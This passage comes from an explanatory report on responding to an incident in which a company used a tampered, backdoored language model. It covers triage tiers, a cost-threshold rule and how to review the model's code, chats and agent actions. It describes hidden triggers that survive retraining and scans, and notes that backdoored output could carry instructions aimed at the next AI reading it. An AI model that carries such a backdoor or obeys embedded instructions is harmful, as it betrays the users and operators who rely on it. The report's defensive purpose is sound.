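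| Customers who only chatted | They received plain text | Patch and resume | Switch to a clean model | Up: a customer ran a command from an answer. Down: the customer's last chat was before 12 November |
| Team that used the model's code | 340 merged changes | Reinstall | Stop releases and mark the changes | Up: generated code that takes credentials or contacts an unfamiliar address. Down: proof that nobody ran or merged any of it |
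| Team that let the model act | The agent could change money, records and permissions | Assume compromised | Revoke the agent's access | Down: independent records that account for every action |

Neither a clean scan nor further training would move either of the last two groups down, since a backdoor can get past both.

### When the stronger response is worth the cost

Some of these decisions are close, and a simple calculation can help. The company should choose the stronger response when

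p × L > C

Here p is the probability of compromise, L is the loss that the stronger response would avoid, and C is its extra cost. The stronger response is worth its extra cost when p exceeds the threshold C/L.

For the laptop, the stronger response is to wipe it and replace the developer's credentials. That takes 60 more staff hours than deleting the package, which at $100 an hour costs an extra $6,000. If the malware ran, the stronger response would avoid a loss of about $500,000. The threshold is $6,000 ÷ $500,000, or 1.2%.

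With a complete process log, the team puts the chance that the malware ran at 0.2%. Wiping the laptop would then save $1,000 on average, which is less than it costs. If the log had a two-hour gap, the team might put the chance at 5%. The average saving would then be $25,000, which is more than the cost, so the team should wipe the laptop.

| Decision | Extra cost | Loss avoided | Threshold | Estimated probability | Choice |
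|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with a complete log | $6,000 | $500,000 | 1.2% | 0.2% | Patch and resume |
| Laptop with a two-hour gap | $6,000 | $500,000 | 1.2% | 5% | Assume compromised |
| Test container | $1,500 | $20,000 | 7.5% | 1% | Reinstall |
| Machines that ran the model's code | $150,000 | $1,000,000 | 15% | 2.4% | Reinstall |
| Systems the agent could change | $80,000 | $2,000,000 | 4% | 8% | Assume compromised |

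The team thinks there is an 80% chance that the alteration to the model is a harmful backdoor and, if so, a 10% chance that the trigger came up in the operations team's work, for a combined chance of 8%. For the code, it multiplies the same two figures by a 30% chance that the backdoor wrote code that was itself malicious rather than merely insecure, which gives 2.4%.

L is the loss avoided, which can be much smaller than the total loss. If an attacker would do half the damage before staff finished replacing the credentials, the stronger response would avoid only $250,000 and the laptop's threshold would rise to 2.4%. Replacing the credentials faster would avoid more of the loss and lower the threshold.

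L should also include other people's losses. Suppose the clinics would bear $450,000 of the $500,000. If Larkfield counted only its own $50,000, the threshold would be 12%, and the company would patch the laptop with the two-hour gap because its customers bore most of the risk.

### How much to trust the probability

Nobody can measure these probabilities directly. Larkfield has no record of a hundred similar incidents to count, and the 10% chance that the trigger came up is little more than a guess. But the team only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If every plausible estimate for the container is between 0.1% and 3%, and they all lead to the same choice, the team doesn't need an exact figure.

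The decision is harder when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Suppose three engineers look at a laptop with a short gap in its log and put the chance of compromise at 0.1%, 0.5% and 6%. If the company trusts all three equally, it should wipe the laptop, because their average is 2.2%, which is above the 1.2% threshold. A majority vote would favour patching, but it would ignore how far the 6% estimate is above the threshold.

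Checking further may be cheaper than either response. If a second log could settle the question for $400, the company would spend that and, 2.2% of the time, another $6,000 to wipe the laptop. The average would be $532, compared with $6,000 for wiping it straight away. The check must be reliable and quick for this to work. After the second LiteLLM attack, in October, someone was testing stolen keys within hours, so an hour would be a sensible limit.

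For the agent, the chance that the trigger came up could plausibly be as low as 1% or as high as 40%, so the overall probability could be anywhere from 0.8% to 32%. The 4% threshold is well inside that range. Larkfield should still remove the agent's write access at once, because that costs little and is easy to undo. The company can examine the records for a day before paying for the full $80,000 search and reset, but the group stays in the top tier meanwhile.

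A company can also go wrong by applying the rule to one machine at a time. If the same malware analysis put 20 laptops in the lower tier, one mistake in that analysis could mean that all 20 are compromised. If the worst case would close the company, it should act at a lower probability than the formula gives, even if the average loss looks acceptable.

### Reviewing what the model produced

Larkfield used work produced by the tampered model for 19 days. Replacing the weights leaves that work in place, so the company also has to check it, a task that ordinary malware does not create.

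Besides the 340 code changes and 60,000 chat replies, the model took 4,800 actions through tools. It sorted 2,100 messages from pet owners into "urgent" and "routine" and labelled 15,000 support requests that Larkfield planned to use to train a smaller model. Some of this work may be harmful, but most of it is probably fine.

OWASP advises companies to reassess all outputs from the period of compromise and check them with another provider's model or an internal process. This advice is for models used through a provider's online service, but it makes just as much sense for downloaded models. Larkfield can't check everything at once, so it has to decide which outputs to check first.

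When the team decides what to handle first, it helps to ask how much worse each harm would become if left until tomorrow. Irreversible harm is worse than reversible harm, but ranking strictly by severity could waste the first day on damage that is already beyond repair.

By that test, the team should first check the messages marked "routine", starting with the newest. An animal whose owner wrote last night may still need urgent treatment, while a mistake from 13 November has probably had its consequences already. The team should then check refunds that the bank hasn't yet paid and permissions that are still in force. It should also look early for deleted appointments, because Larkfield keeps backups for only 30 days.

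Reviewers check the generated code next, as long as releases have stopped. They begin with code that handles logins, payments and the build process, and with any new packages the model added. They may find it easier to rewrite a short change than to prove it safe. The labels can wait if nobody trains on them in the meantime. If someone has already trained the smaller model on them, that model may be compromised too.

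Each type of output needs a different check. For tool actions, the team should compare the agent's log with records the agent could not change, such as the payment company's. It should look for actions that nobody requested and for requested actions with the wrong details.

The company can run the original messages through a known-good copy of the model and compare the answers. Language models give varying answers to the same input, so some disagreement is normal. Suppose two runs of the clean copy disagree with each other on 3% of the messages, and a clean run disagrees with the tampered model on 4%. That is 84 of the 2,100 messages, and chance alone would account for about 63. The team can't tell from the numbers which of the 84 are suspicious, but a vet can read them all in an afternoon.

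Random sampling is less useful for the 60,000 chat replies. If reviewers read 300 at random and find nothing harmful, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the replies are harmful. That could still leave almost 600 harmful replies, and a backdoor with a rare trigger might have affected only five. It is better to search all the replies for links, commands, drug doses and requests for passwords, then read a sample of the rest.

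Another AI model can help with the reading, but it should not be the tampered model or anything derived from it. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers may also target AI tools used in an investigation and suggests running those tools in isolation. Text from a backdoored model could, for example, contain instructions meant for the next model that reads it.

### If nobody kept the prompts and outputs

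Larkfield could do most of this only because it had kept its logs. If it had deleted them after 14 days, it would have had no logs of the model's first five days of work on 1 December.

Running the model again can't recreate the missing outputs. The Coalition for Secure AI advises keeping raw outputs because a model generally won't give exactly the same output twice, even for the same input. The company also doesn't have the prompts, so it can't rerun the model on the same input.

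The results of the work may still exist elsewhere. Code is in the repository, refunds are in the payment company's records, and changes to appointments may be in the database's own log. Web server logs can show who used the chat page and when, and customers may have kept copies of their conversations. The team can build a partial list from these sources and review it in the same order.

The company should assume that nobody has checked any work it can't reconstruct. It can make important decisions again from the original messages, withdraw permissions and ask managers to grant them again, and restore records from a backup made before 12 November. Restoring the whole database would erase 19 days of legitimate appointments, so staff would have to re-enter those or restore only the affected records. The company should tell customers about chats it can't review, with enough detail for them to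 recognise a dangerous answer. The operations agent stays in the top tier because, without the missing logs, nobody can show that its actions were harmless.

OWASP points out that prompts may contain confidential information and that storing them raises privacy concerns, which is a reason not to keep every prompt forever. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small record for a long time, with the time, the user's session, the model's exact revision and any tool actions, and to delete the full text sooner. The hijacked publisher took four weeks to announce the altered weights, so a two-week limit is probably too short.

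### What the published guidance covers

Published guidance supports many of these steps, but no single guide covers them all. Nelson and colleagues wrote for incidents of every kind and left out most technical instructions because the details change too often for a fixed document. Their advice on setting priorities works for both of Larkfield's faults. They recommend using likelihood and impact, but they leave the calculation to each organisation and give no formula like the cost rule. They also recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring them, and warn that a superficial search can let an attack continue unnoticed on other systems.

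Their guidance includes AI only in a list of other risks to consider. It has no instructions for judging whether a model's weights are clean or for dealing with the model's past work. A team could follow it carefully, restore a clean model, confirm that the service runs normally and close the incident with all 340 code changes still in the product.

OWASP gives much more guidance on tampered models. In its chapter on supply chain attacks, it advises responders to check whether important business processes depend on a model's outputs before taking it offline, then to compare its files with signed originals. For recovery, it suggests replacing the model, returning to a known-good version, retraining on verified data or restricting the model to limited use. That chapter has no step for rechecking past outputs, although another includes assessing the effects on business processes and users.

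It suggests further training to harden a model that an attacker may have influenced, and lists a tool for removing backdoors this way. Backdoors often survived retraining in experiments, so retraining an altered model is not enough to justify putting it back into service. Training a new model from scratch on verified data is much safer, but few companies that download a large model could afford it.

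The Coalition for Secure AI's framework is strongest on evidence. It names backdoors as a type of incident and recommends returning to a secure version, disabling an agent's tools and recording the agent's actions. But many of its questions for investigators are about attackers who manipulate prompts or get past a model's safeguards, whereas a backdoor's trigger could appear in an ordinary request. None of its six sample playbooks (step-by-step response plans) is for a model that arrives with altered weights. One is for finding poisoned training data, but a company that downloaded only the finished model usually doesn't have that data.

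The same gap appears in advice on software supply chains. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend preparing plans for hijacked packages, packages that imitate a company's internal ones, attacks on build systems and compromised developer machines. Larkfield could use those plans for the library but would have to write its own for the model.

NIST is working on more specific advice. It released a draft Cyber AI Profile in December 2025, according to National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026). Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports that the draft covers setting criteria for triaging and confirming AI incidents. A table like Larkfield's would be one way to set them. NIST has also proposed updating its incident-response practices for attacks on AI and writing separate recommendations for AI misuse and malfunction. Its slides, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity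 incidents*, still list as an open question which example incidents would justify new guidance.
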